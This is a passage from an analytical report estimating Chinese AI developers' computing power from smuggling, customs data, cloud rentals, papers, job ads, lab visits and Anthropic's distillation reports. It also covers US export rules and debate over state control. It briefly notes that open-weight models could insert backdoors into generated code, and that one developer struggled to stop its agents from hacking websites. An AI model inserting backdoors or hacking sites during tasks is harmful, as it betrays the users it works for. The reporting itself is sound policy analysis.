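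The demand estimate is still useful for checking extreme claims. If Corvino's workload estimates are roughly right, 100,000 H100e would very likely be too few for China's needs. But we can't use the demand estimate to tell whether China has 1.5 million or 3 million.

### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher smuggling figure than Zakaria does. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI approached the problem from both ends of the trade. One calculation starts with chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains:

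Smuggled chips = alleged diversions × share that reached China ÷ share that anyone detected

The alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 and the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, for about 111,000, together nine-tenths of the total. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but the inventory gap doesn't show where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

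The estimate depends even more on the share of smuggling that is detected. Nobody knows this share, but Epoch AI's central assumption is a quarter, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose investigators have found 150,000 H100e that reached China. If they detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. At 10 per cent it is 1.5 million, and at 80 per cent it is under 190,000.

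Epoch AI's other calculation multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found dozens of dealers in 2024, some with a handful of chips and others with thousands. This method gives about 700,000 H100e, compared with about 530,000 for the diversion method. The two estimates are reasonably close, but their ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway.

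The estimates from Epoch AI, ChinaTalk and CNAS are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for the dealers. Epoch AI arrives at a higher total mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells.

SemiAnalysis estimates that smuggled chips in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, which suggests an even higher figure. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million H100e. This comparison is rough because the chip mixes and dates differ, but it puts SemiAnalysis's estimate near the top of Epoch AI's range.

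### The Malaysian trade gap

Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on dealers or prosecutors. When goods travel from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record them as exports and China should record them as imports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

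The $3.2 billion gap makes sense if smugglers lied to Malaysian officials but not to Chinese ones. An exporter has good reason to hide restricted chips in Malaysia, where officials may pass information to Washington. The importer has much less to fear from an honest declaration, because selling the chips is legal in China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

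Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, though. China may record where a server was made while Malaysia records where it went next, so a shipment through Singapore or Hong Kong can appear in one set of figures and not the other. Some of the servers may also contain no AI chips. But shipments that dealers falsely described to Chinese customs would not appear in the gap between the two sets of figures. The gap is good evidence of large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but a poor measure of the total.

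C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also looked for diverted chips in trade data. Its search covered only six months and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention, so it believes its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

### China's share of the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million of about 20 million Nvidia H100 equivalents. Google alone had about 5 million. The estimate for China includes legally purchased Nvidia and AMD chips and Huawei's chips, but not smuggled or rented ones.

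ChinaTalk's figures for the same categories add up to about 1.16 million H100e. This match is expected because Zakaria took most of these figures from Epoch AI.

Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise China's share to about 9 per cent. In October 2026 Epoch AI separately estimated from customs records that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there. Customs records can include smuggled chips that importers declared, so it makes sense that this share is closer to 9 per cent than to 5. However, the customs estimate counts chips by where they went, while the other counts them by who owns them.

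All these figures go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI, so an estimate for the end of 2025 is of little use in judging a new cluster in December 2026.

### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes its own totals. A reader commenting on Zakaria's article linked to a government speech that reportedly put China's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). This figure needs confirmation. The comment also does not specify the numerical precision, which affects the total because a chip can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

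An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 0.989 petaflops, and about double that at 8 bits. The same official total therefore gives two very different answers:

- If it refers to 16-bit operations: 1,590,000 ÷ 0.989 = about 1.6 million H100e
- If it refers to 8-bit operations: 1,590,000 ÷ 1.978 = about 800,000 H100e

The 16-bit reading is more plausible. ChinaTalk estimates that legal imports and Chinese-made chips alone come to nearly 1.4 million H100e, and that smuggled chips bring the total inside China to 1.8 million. The 16-bit reading, 1.6 million, falls between these totals, while 800,000 would mean that officials had missed a large part of the legal stock.

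Even a confirmed total would be an imperfect measure of computing power. Officials may count old or unfinished data centres, and local governments have reason to exaggerate what they have built. Officials would also presumably leave a secret military cluster out of a number given in a public speech.

### From a country to one company

The national total limits how much computing power any one project could use. Even if Beijing could pool every chip in China for one project, that project would have about as much computing power as OpenAI alone, based on ChinaTalk's central figure of 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million. In practice, Chinese developers compete for their chips, and most of those chips are used to serve customers.

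The ceiling is much too high to show what one developer is doing. If a company secretly assembled a tenth of the chips in China, or 180,000 H100e, it would have almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train V3, and more than Corvino allows for all training in the country. The national estimate would not change, because it already included those chips. Even if smugglers had added all 180,000 to that total, the increase would be small compared with the estimate's range, which is 3 million wide.

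Epoch AI can't yet divide the total among companies. Its ownership data group all Chinese buyers together, and its data on use cover no Chinese developer. Researchers at the Federal Reserve (2026) had a similar problem with a database of large computing clusters. They treated its Chinese figures as minimums, because those figures included only verified systems, and left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

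For individual companies, the public evidence consists mostly of fragments:

| Company | Public evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Its chip subsidiary has sold about 470,000 chips (70,500 H100e) | Who uses them, and Alibaba's Nvidia and rented chips |
| ByteDance | A large cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia | A confirmed size, and its chips in China |
| Tencent | A deal to rent 15,000 B200s in Japan (about 37,500 H100e) | Everything else it owns or rents |
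| Zhipu | A computing bill that would rent 12,000–25,000 H100-class chips | Leased equipment and chips for serving customers |
| MiniMax | Payments to Alibaba that would rent about 4,500 H100-class chips | Other suppliers |
| Moonshot | No published chip count | Almost everything |

None of these figures covers a company's total computing power, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Moonshot is particularly hard to estimate because it publishes no accounts. In May 2026 a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI visited Moonshot and several other developers, and concluded in *A big lesson of my China visit* that a shortage of computing power was holding Chinese AI back. This suggests Moonshot had fewer chips than it wanted, but doesn't show how many it had.

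American licences may limit one source of computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) cites reports that each Chinese customer may buy at most 75,000 H200s. Known deliveries were far below that limit.

Shared cloud capacity makes it harder to add up the computing power of different companies. When MiniMax rents chips from Alibaba, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* would list them under Alibaba, although MiniMax's models run on them. An analyst who assigned them to both companies would count them twice.

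### Renting chips abroad

Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes how Chinese companies have rented chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in other data centres in Southeast Asia. Customers there often reserve capacity for five to seven years. When Tan wrote in May, such rentals were legal, even in data centres in the United States.

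The site in Johor is the largest uncertainty in Zakaria's rental estimate. Oracle, an American cloud company, built up the capacity there with ByteDance. A large error in the size of this one cluster would noticeably change the estimate for all of China.

King put wider limits on the rental total. Her lower figure, about 670,000 H100e, comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper figure, she started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022, then subtracted chips owned by companies without a cloud business, sent to China or used by American AI developers. That left about 9 million, the most that Chinese companies could conceivably have rented. King thinks the actual total is probably nearer the lower figure.

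Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use chips abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection is weak because chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, but the engineers can be far away. Engineers can also bring the data with them. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to take the finished models home.

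Tan argues that a single renter may matter less than the total suggests, because INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells could adapt a leading model but are far too few to train a new one. Whether they are too few depends on the model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and INF Tech's chips equal about 5,750 H100 equivalents by ChinaTalk's conversion. In theory, INF Tech could have repeated V3's final training run in about three weeks, although a leading model in 2026 needs much more computing power.

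### What cloud companies and Washington can see

A cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips the customer reserves and how heavily the customer uses them. Tan writes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but have the technical ability. American intelligence agencies can also demand information from American providers about foreigners abroad. The US government may therefore be able to observe the chips a Chinese developer rents more easily than those the developer owns in China.

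Little is publicly known about how much computing Chinese companies rent from cloud providers. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him. The cloud companies may not know the full answer, because a customer can rent through a shell company or split a job between several providers. Tan suspects that Chinese firms prefer data centres outside the United States partly because American agencies have less power to collect information there.

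US officials and lawmakers have proposed several ways to learn more or to restrict the rentals. Their status in early December 2026 is roughly as follows:

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule | Makes American cloud companies verify foreign customers | Proposed in January 2024 but not implemented |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department treat remote use of chips as an export | Passed by the House, not by the Senate |
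| Cloud Security Act | Lets cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in the House in June |
| China AI Power Report Act | Requires a yearly government assessment of China's AI capabilities | Introduced in the Senate in August |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | Requires licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | In force since November 19 |

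The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The November rule changed that policy. It also requires data centres to check whether a customer has Chinese owners, including indirect ones, which should make shell companies less useful.

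The rule still leaves gaps. Morrison Foerster explain that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that work as a unit. A developer might stay below it by renting about 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train one very large model, but it would work for experiments and for serving users. Because the rule concerns overseas data centres, rentals inside the United States probably fall outside it. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both kinds of rental.

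The Cloud Security Act would do less to identify customers, because reporting would be optional. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the act as a way for providers to alert the Commerce Department to suspicious use. A provider that earned a lot from a Chinese customer would have little reason to report that customer.

The reporting bill could be the most useful one for people outside government. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) says that the bill's assessment would cover China's chips, data centres and computing capacity, and would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. The first assessment would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

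Stricter rules could also reduce what Washington can see. If Chinese developers lose access to rented Nvidia chips, some will move their work to Huawei chips or smuggled Blackwells in China, where no American company keeps the records. Tan suggests this may be one reason the US government left the rentals alone for so long.

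## What papers, model weights, job advertisements and visits reveal

Cloud companies keep their rental records private, but Chinese developers publish much about the models they train. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu release the weights of their main models, usually with a technical report on the design. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders can examine leading Chinese models much more closely than leading American ones.

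In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison quotes the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who points out that the developers keep their training data closed. Even with open weights, outsiders therefore can't rule out that a model would insert back doors into the code it writes for them.

The developers disclose even less about work in progress. They publish partly to get noticed, and publishing details of an unfinished model wins no users and might help a rival. A technical report usually comes out with the model or later, so it describes choices the engineers made months earlier.

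### Estimating the computing behind a released model

For a model with published details, outsiders can estimate how much computing its main training run took:

Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the chips perform about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. Most large Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the model, so only the parameters in that part count.

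Meituan, the delivery company, released enough detail about its LongCat 2.0 model to do the sum. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active at a time, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = about 1.0 × 10^25 operations

Someone who used the headline figure of 1.6 trillion parameters would get an answer 33 times too high.

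Training compute is harder to estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The model activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, but Moonshot hasn't disclosed the number of training tokens. Cunningham assumes 35 trillion, the figure for LongCat, and estimates 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The plain formula gives slightly less, about 2.2 × 10^25, but the assumed number of tokens affects the estimate much more. With 20 trillion tokens it would be 1.2 × 10^25, and with 60 trillion, 3.7 × 10^25.

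Even so, the estimate is good enough to show that K3 is probably well below 10^26 operations, the threshold in both California's law and China's draft export catalogue. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach it. K3 does exceed the draft catalogue's other threshold, 2 trillion parameters, which can be checked without an estimate.

The formula omits some of the work inside the model, such as relating the words of a long text to one another and choosing which experts to use. It also leaves out post-training, failed runs and earlier experiments. Cunningham suggests that a final run typically takes a fifth of a project's computing. If that holds for K3, the whole project took more than 10^26 operations. Outsiders also can't apply the formula to a model they have never heard of.

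Small technical details can also help identify hardware. Meituan said it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, which it did not name, and that each had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. Cunningham notes that the memory limit rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 chips, which have more, and suggests the older 910B or a similar chip. He estimates that the training run needed about 1.7 million chip-days, or roughly a month on 50,000 chips.

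Meituan's account is therefore plausible and is the best public evidence that a Chinese company can train a large model on Chinese chips. But Meituan did not say how long the training run took or how much time it lost to failures. Those figures would show how well the chips work, and a rival would want them more than the number of chips.

### What 1,604 job advertisements show

Job advertisements describe work a company has yet to do, and a company that wants good applicants has to describe that work fairly accurately. In June 2026, Wu, Denain and Ho of Epoch AI collected the openings at DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance for *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026). Epoch AI had already done a similar study of American developers.

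The advertisements show that the companies still depend on Nvidia. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, so it presumably ran them on Nvidia chips. In a different posting, ByteDance preferred applicants who knew chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Zhipu boasted that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips, but that model has 16 billion parameters, probably a tenth to a hundredth as many as Zhipu's largest.

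Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely pre-train large ones on them. The traces of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's V4 fit this guess, while LongCat would be an exception.

Several start-ups that used to rent their computing also seem to be building data centres. MiniMax was recruiting people to help build its own, and Moonshot was hiring staff to buy cloud capacity and data centres. DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, where an American official had said it probably kept its Blackwell chips. The advertisement makes it more likely that DeepSeek has a site there, but doesn't show which chips are there.

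Some job postings show which customers the companies seek. Zhipu advertised for sales staff to pursue government bodies and state-owned companies, including in energy and finance, and for someone to win business in the United States from the world's 500 largest companies. Only one of DeepSeek's 47 openings in June was in sales. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had to earn money, but the company was apparently in no hurry to hire salespeople.

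Wu and colleagues could not learn how many chips any company had. They also found nothing in the job advertisements about renting computing power abroad, although other evidence suggests that Chinese companies rent a great deal of it. The omission shows that a company can easily keep a sensitive subject out of its advertisements, perhaps by recruiting through personal contacts.

Job advertisements collected over time would be more useful than a single snapshot. If a developer promised to stop training larger models but kept advertising for pre-training engineers, outsiders would have an early warning that is easy to obtain. This might stop working once the company realised that foreigners were reading its advertisements.

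### What visitors saw

A group of American and British writers and researchers spent nine days visiting Chinese developers around the start of May 2026. Lambert, who works on open models at the American research institute Ai2, describes the trip in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. The Understanding AI writer who reported a shortage of computing power was also on the trip, so the two accounts are not independent.

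Everyone Lambert met wanted more Nvidia chips. They spoke well of Huawei's chips for running models, and many of the companies had some. Nearly all the developers also used Anthropic's Claude to write software, although Anthropic does not offer it in China. Lambert heard many mentions of government help, but too few details to judge how much it mattered. He saw no hint that China's top leaders influenced technical decisions.

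The hosts had good reason to impress their guests. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group, warns that the people they met were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". The Beijing News quoted an anonymous participant who called the visit a good opportunity to spread Chinese models' influence overseas. The visitors usually met only a few people at each company, often in formal conference rooms where they could hardly ask about the party-state.

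Lambert wrote that the developers showed nothing but respect for one another. A reader of the article who said he worked at one of the companies replied that the rivalry between them was real and that staff had probably not wanted to show it to a visitor. If the hosts hid ordinary rivalry, they would surely have hidden a military contract too.

I give more weight to remarks that reflected badly on the hosts, because someone trying to charm a foreign audience would have little reason to make them. Technicians at Moonshot, for example, told the visitors that AI safety research was "overrated" and that, with so little computing power, they had little need to study the dangers of superintelligence.

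Complaints about chips are harder to weigh because they embarrass officials who promote Huawei but also help the Chinese case against American export controls. Visitors to a large AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 heard several people argue that the controls made AI less safe by leaving developers with too little computing power for tests (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Practitioners there also described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind. Graylin concluded that Chinese companies still train their leading models largely on Blackwell-class chips, which they access through partners abroad.

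Leaders of Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing weights. That same month, Reuters reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access with some of the companies. A visitor cannot tell whether the leaders were unaware of these discussions, whether the limits under discussion were narrower than a ban on open weights, or whether the leaders preferred not to tell a foreigner.

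The visits produced better evidence about how the companies work. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter by another traveller, Kevin Xu, describes interns who stay for a year or two with full access to data, computing and internal systems. Most are doctoral students. Lambert adds that researchers often move between companies. A secret program would be unlikely to work this way, since each student who leaves takes some knowledge of it along. A company could still keep a small team apart from the interns.

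Former staff also sometimes talk in public. Zhang Chi worked at ByteDance's AI lab from 2025 to 2026, then became an assistant professor at Peking University. Zhang discussed the ByteDance job on a podcast, Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*.

### Distillation and the records of American developers

Chinese companies use American AI models, so the models' developers can see some of what those companies do. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek staff had evaded its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security, an American law and policy website. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot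 and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the figure for May to July at more than 151 million. Alibaba may have used Claude more heavily that summer, or Anthropic may have got better at recognising its accounts.

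The September totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The last column gives a rough daily average.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
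| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total number of exchanges with Claude is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Anthropic may have picked DeepSeek's busiest two weeks, though. Some exchanges produced no training data, because Moonshot and DeepSeek also used Claude to answer some of their own customers.

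Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic to identify the company behind each account. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, so it benefits if people believe they copy. But it explained how it identified them. In February it matched technical details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies that had seen the same activity confirmed some of its findings. China's internet regulator questioned DeepSeek and Moonshot in response to the September report. Several of these companies very likely distilled models on a large scale, although the exact counts are uncertain.

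*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, and calls distillation the "core" of their strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data.

The advisory contains at least one mistake or careless description. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but both came out months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but that wouldn't explain Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025, when the advisory says this distillation ended. The agencies have intelligence that outsiders lack, but not every detail in the advisory is reliable.

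The volume of data also casts doubt on the claim that distillation is the "core" of the strategy. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total about 755 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of the 35 trillion that Meituan used for LongCat. That is too little to replace pre-training, but distilled answers can still greatly improve a model in post-training. Anthropic reports that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these companies collected produced large gains in coding and reasoning.

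### The companies' replies

The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. Alibaba had not replied to Global Times in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese developer SenseTime, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to protect its monopoly. In its September report, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

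In a July dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," pointing out that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

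Xian was right that nobody could have built K3 from Fable's answers in two weeks. Moonshot could have used some of those answers in the last stage of post-training, but Anthropic's September report doesn't support that either, because its account of Moonshot concerns the older Opus models. Xian's joke doesn't cover those models, and Moonshot could have spent months collecting answers from them before K3 came out.

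China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It named none of these companies, but the claim about them is easy to believe because anyone can download the models. Shen also quotes AI experts who called the accusations "political" and objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Whether distillation counts as theft is a legal question that doesn't affect what distillation reveals about a developer's computing power.

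### Why capability is a poorer guide to computing power

An impressive release from DeepSeek or Moonshot is weak evidence of a hidden cluster, because the model may have gained part of its ability from Claude through distillation. Without distillation, a strong model would be fairly good evidence of a large training effort. An analyst could compare it with an American model of similar ability, allow for recent savings in engineering, and estimate how much computing the Chinese developer had used. If the model was partly distilled from Claude, that estimate would be too high, because some of the computing was done on American chips.

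Anthropic argues that people are wrong to take the rapid progress of Chinese companies as proof that export controls have failed. The opposite mistake is to credit distillation with all of this progress. K3's main training run still took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, and Moonshot had to find the chips for it. The formula avoids both errors because it uses a model's size and data, not its test scores.

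Changes in access to American models could show how much distillation matters. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's argument that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. In October, Anthropic announced that its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If the agencies are right that distillation is the "core" of the strategy, Chinese models should fall noticeably behind in 2027. But the November rule on renting chips abroad could have the same effect, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was the cause.

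Blocking distillers also deprives observers of information, because Anthropic learns what these companies are doing from their use of Claude. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and watched the company redirect nearly half its traffic within 24 hours when a new Claude model appeared. It also noticed Zhipu pursuing hacking skills ahead of its GLM 5.3 model. Hardly any other source shows outsiders what a Chinese developer is working on now. The public sees only what Anthropic chooses to publish.

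### Safety reports and the use of AI in research

Outsiders can test the safety of an open model without the developer's help, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Only the developer can describe the risks of models it has not released, or explain how it would decide whether to release them.

Chinese developers seem to do less of this than the leading American ones. A Beijing-based observer said on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Inside China's AI Ecosystem* that top Chinese labs did not commit to policies like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which tie safeguards to a model's abilities. Zhipu did sign a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. At the Shanghai conference, Graylin found that developers generally treated safety as obeying government rules, which mostly concern political content and information security.

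Companies can also do safety work without publishing it. A developer who trained AI agents told Lingua Sinica that the hardest problem was stopping them from hacking websites. The team had written its own safety framework, drawing on work by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation of R1 when it published the model in *Nature*, so outside reviewers can sometimes get a company to disclose information it would otherwise withhold.

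The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades developers on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades in the D range, as did the American companies xAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a C+. The institute relies heavily on what companies publish, so a low grade can mean poor safety or poor disclosure.

Chinese evaluators may not see unreleased models either. Triolo, writing in the same collection as Graylin, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable of these evaluators, but finds little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's model before release. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it has a conflict of interest when it evaluates competitors.

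Outsiders also need to know how much of a developer's research AI does, because a company whose models speed up its own research could advance quickly without buying more chips. It is unclear whether any of the five Chinese developers publishes figures on this. The visitors' accounts mention none, though they describe many engineers working with Claude. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to study model designs and build training environments, that Zhipu used it to grade and filter training data, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Some Chinese companies were therefore using AI for serious research by the summer of 2026. Anthropic can't see how much of this kind of work the companies give to their own models.

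## Companies or state programs: the competing answers

When observers lack evidence, they tend to rely on a general idea of what a Chinese company is. Some see the developers as instruments of the state, and others see them as private businesses under constraint. A third group, mostly academics, thinks neither description fits.

### Instruments of the state

Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chair of the House China committee, write in their November 2026 report that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing".

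The chairmen's argument does not depend on officials running the companies day to day. China's cabinet, the State Council, wants the country's open-source AI to have "international influence", and scholars at a state academy have written about using cheap exports to tie foreign customers to Chinese technology. A developer that gives away a good model at a loss serves that policy, whatever its founder intends, and the chairmen argue that state money helps it bear the loss.

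A precedent also supports the chairmen's view. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. If AI follows the same course, a government that waits for proof that Beijing has misused its power will act too late. An opening for espionage exists even before anyone uses it, and CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese AI systems create such openings, which China's security services are uniquely placed to exploit.

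People who see the companies as state programs have a good reply to arguments based on the founders' votes or the competition between developers. A government can leave a company alone for ten years and then give it the one order that matters. Competition doesn't prove independence either, since the Soviet aircraft designers Mikoyan and Sukhoi competed with each other even though the state owned both design bureaus.

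The phrase "answer to" is the weak point because it can mean either that officials could direct a developer or that they already do. The public evidence mostly supports the first meaning. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the chairmen's sources as hearings, classified briefings, agency advisories and briefings from three American companies that use the models. Airbnb can explain why it chose Qwen but is unlikely to know who gives Alibaba orders.

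Some of the public evidence linking the companies to the state is also weak. According to CyberScoop, an earlier House report on DeepSeek noted that the company belongs to a state-sponsored innovation corridor in Hangzhou, but plenty of ordinary start-ups work in such zones. Even witnesses who want a tough response sometimes distinguish the companies from the state. In testimony to the House China committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood named "Chinese AI companies and state-backed operatives" as separate groups and gave "promises of fortune" as a motive.

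### Private businesses under constraint

Public chatbots in mainland China must be registered with the internet regulator, so its lists are a rough census of the industry. In *China's AI Landscape*, an article for ChinaTalk, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from these lists up to November 2025. The records cover generative AI services and the algorithms that produce text, images, sound and video.

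Private companies have dominated development of new models and deployment of existing ones since 2023. State bodies have become more active but remain secondary. China Mobile registered three models, China Telecom five and the technology group Inspur seven. Universities and public institutes mostly build narrow tools, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers.

The leading developers' products also vary more than we would expect in a national sprint towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Qian finds that most of these developers register products for particular markets, including shopping, entertainment and office work, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot, which concentrate on large general models for text, are in the minority. Five provinces account for over 80 per cent of development and deployment, partly because their cities compete for AI firms. Shanghai's Xuhui district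 raised its reward for registering a model from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025.

These rewards probably inflate the counts, as Qian acknowledges. The registry also counts all versions of a model family as one entry, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry. More importantly, it leaves out internal, military and overseas work. Private companies would dominate a list of public chatbots even if the state were running a large secret program, because nobody would register it. The registry is good evidence that no central plan governs the commercial market, but it provides almost no information about work outside that market.

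Liang Wenfeng's conduct at DeepSeek also fits the private-business view. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model "spooked" DeepSeek into raising outside money for the first time, so a foreign competitor, not a ministry, seems to have prompted the change. The leaked transcript of Liang's investor meeting has also become more credible, because *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed its contents and dated the meeting to May.

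In that meeting Liang said that DeepSeek works only on what he considers the main line towards AGI, so it ignores video and 3D generation. He complained that too many Chinese companies build large models, which scatters the country's resources, and expected perhaps two big companies and two small ones to remain. He expects falling profits to drive out the rest, whereas a state planner with the same view could merge the companies. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) adds that DeepSeek's researchers choose their own work for about half their time and that Liang seeks consensus before large decisions. Liang was trying to impress investors, but a government assignment might well have impressed them more.

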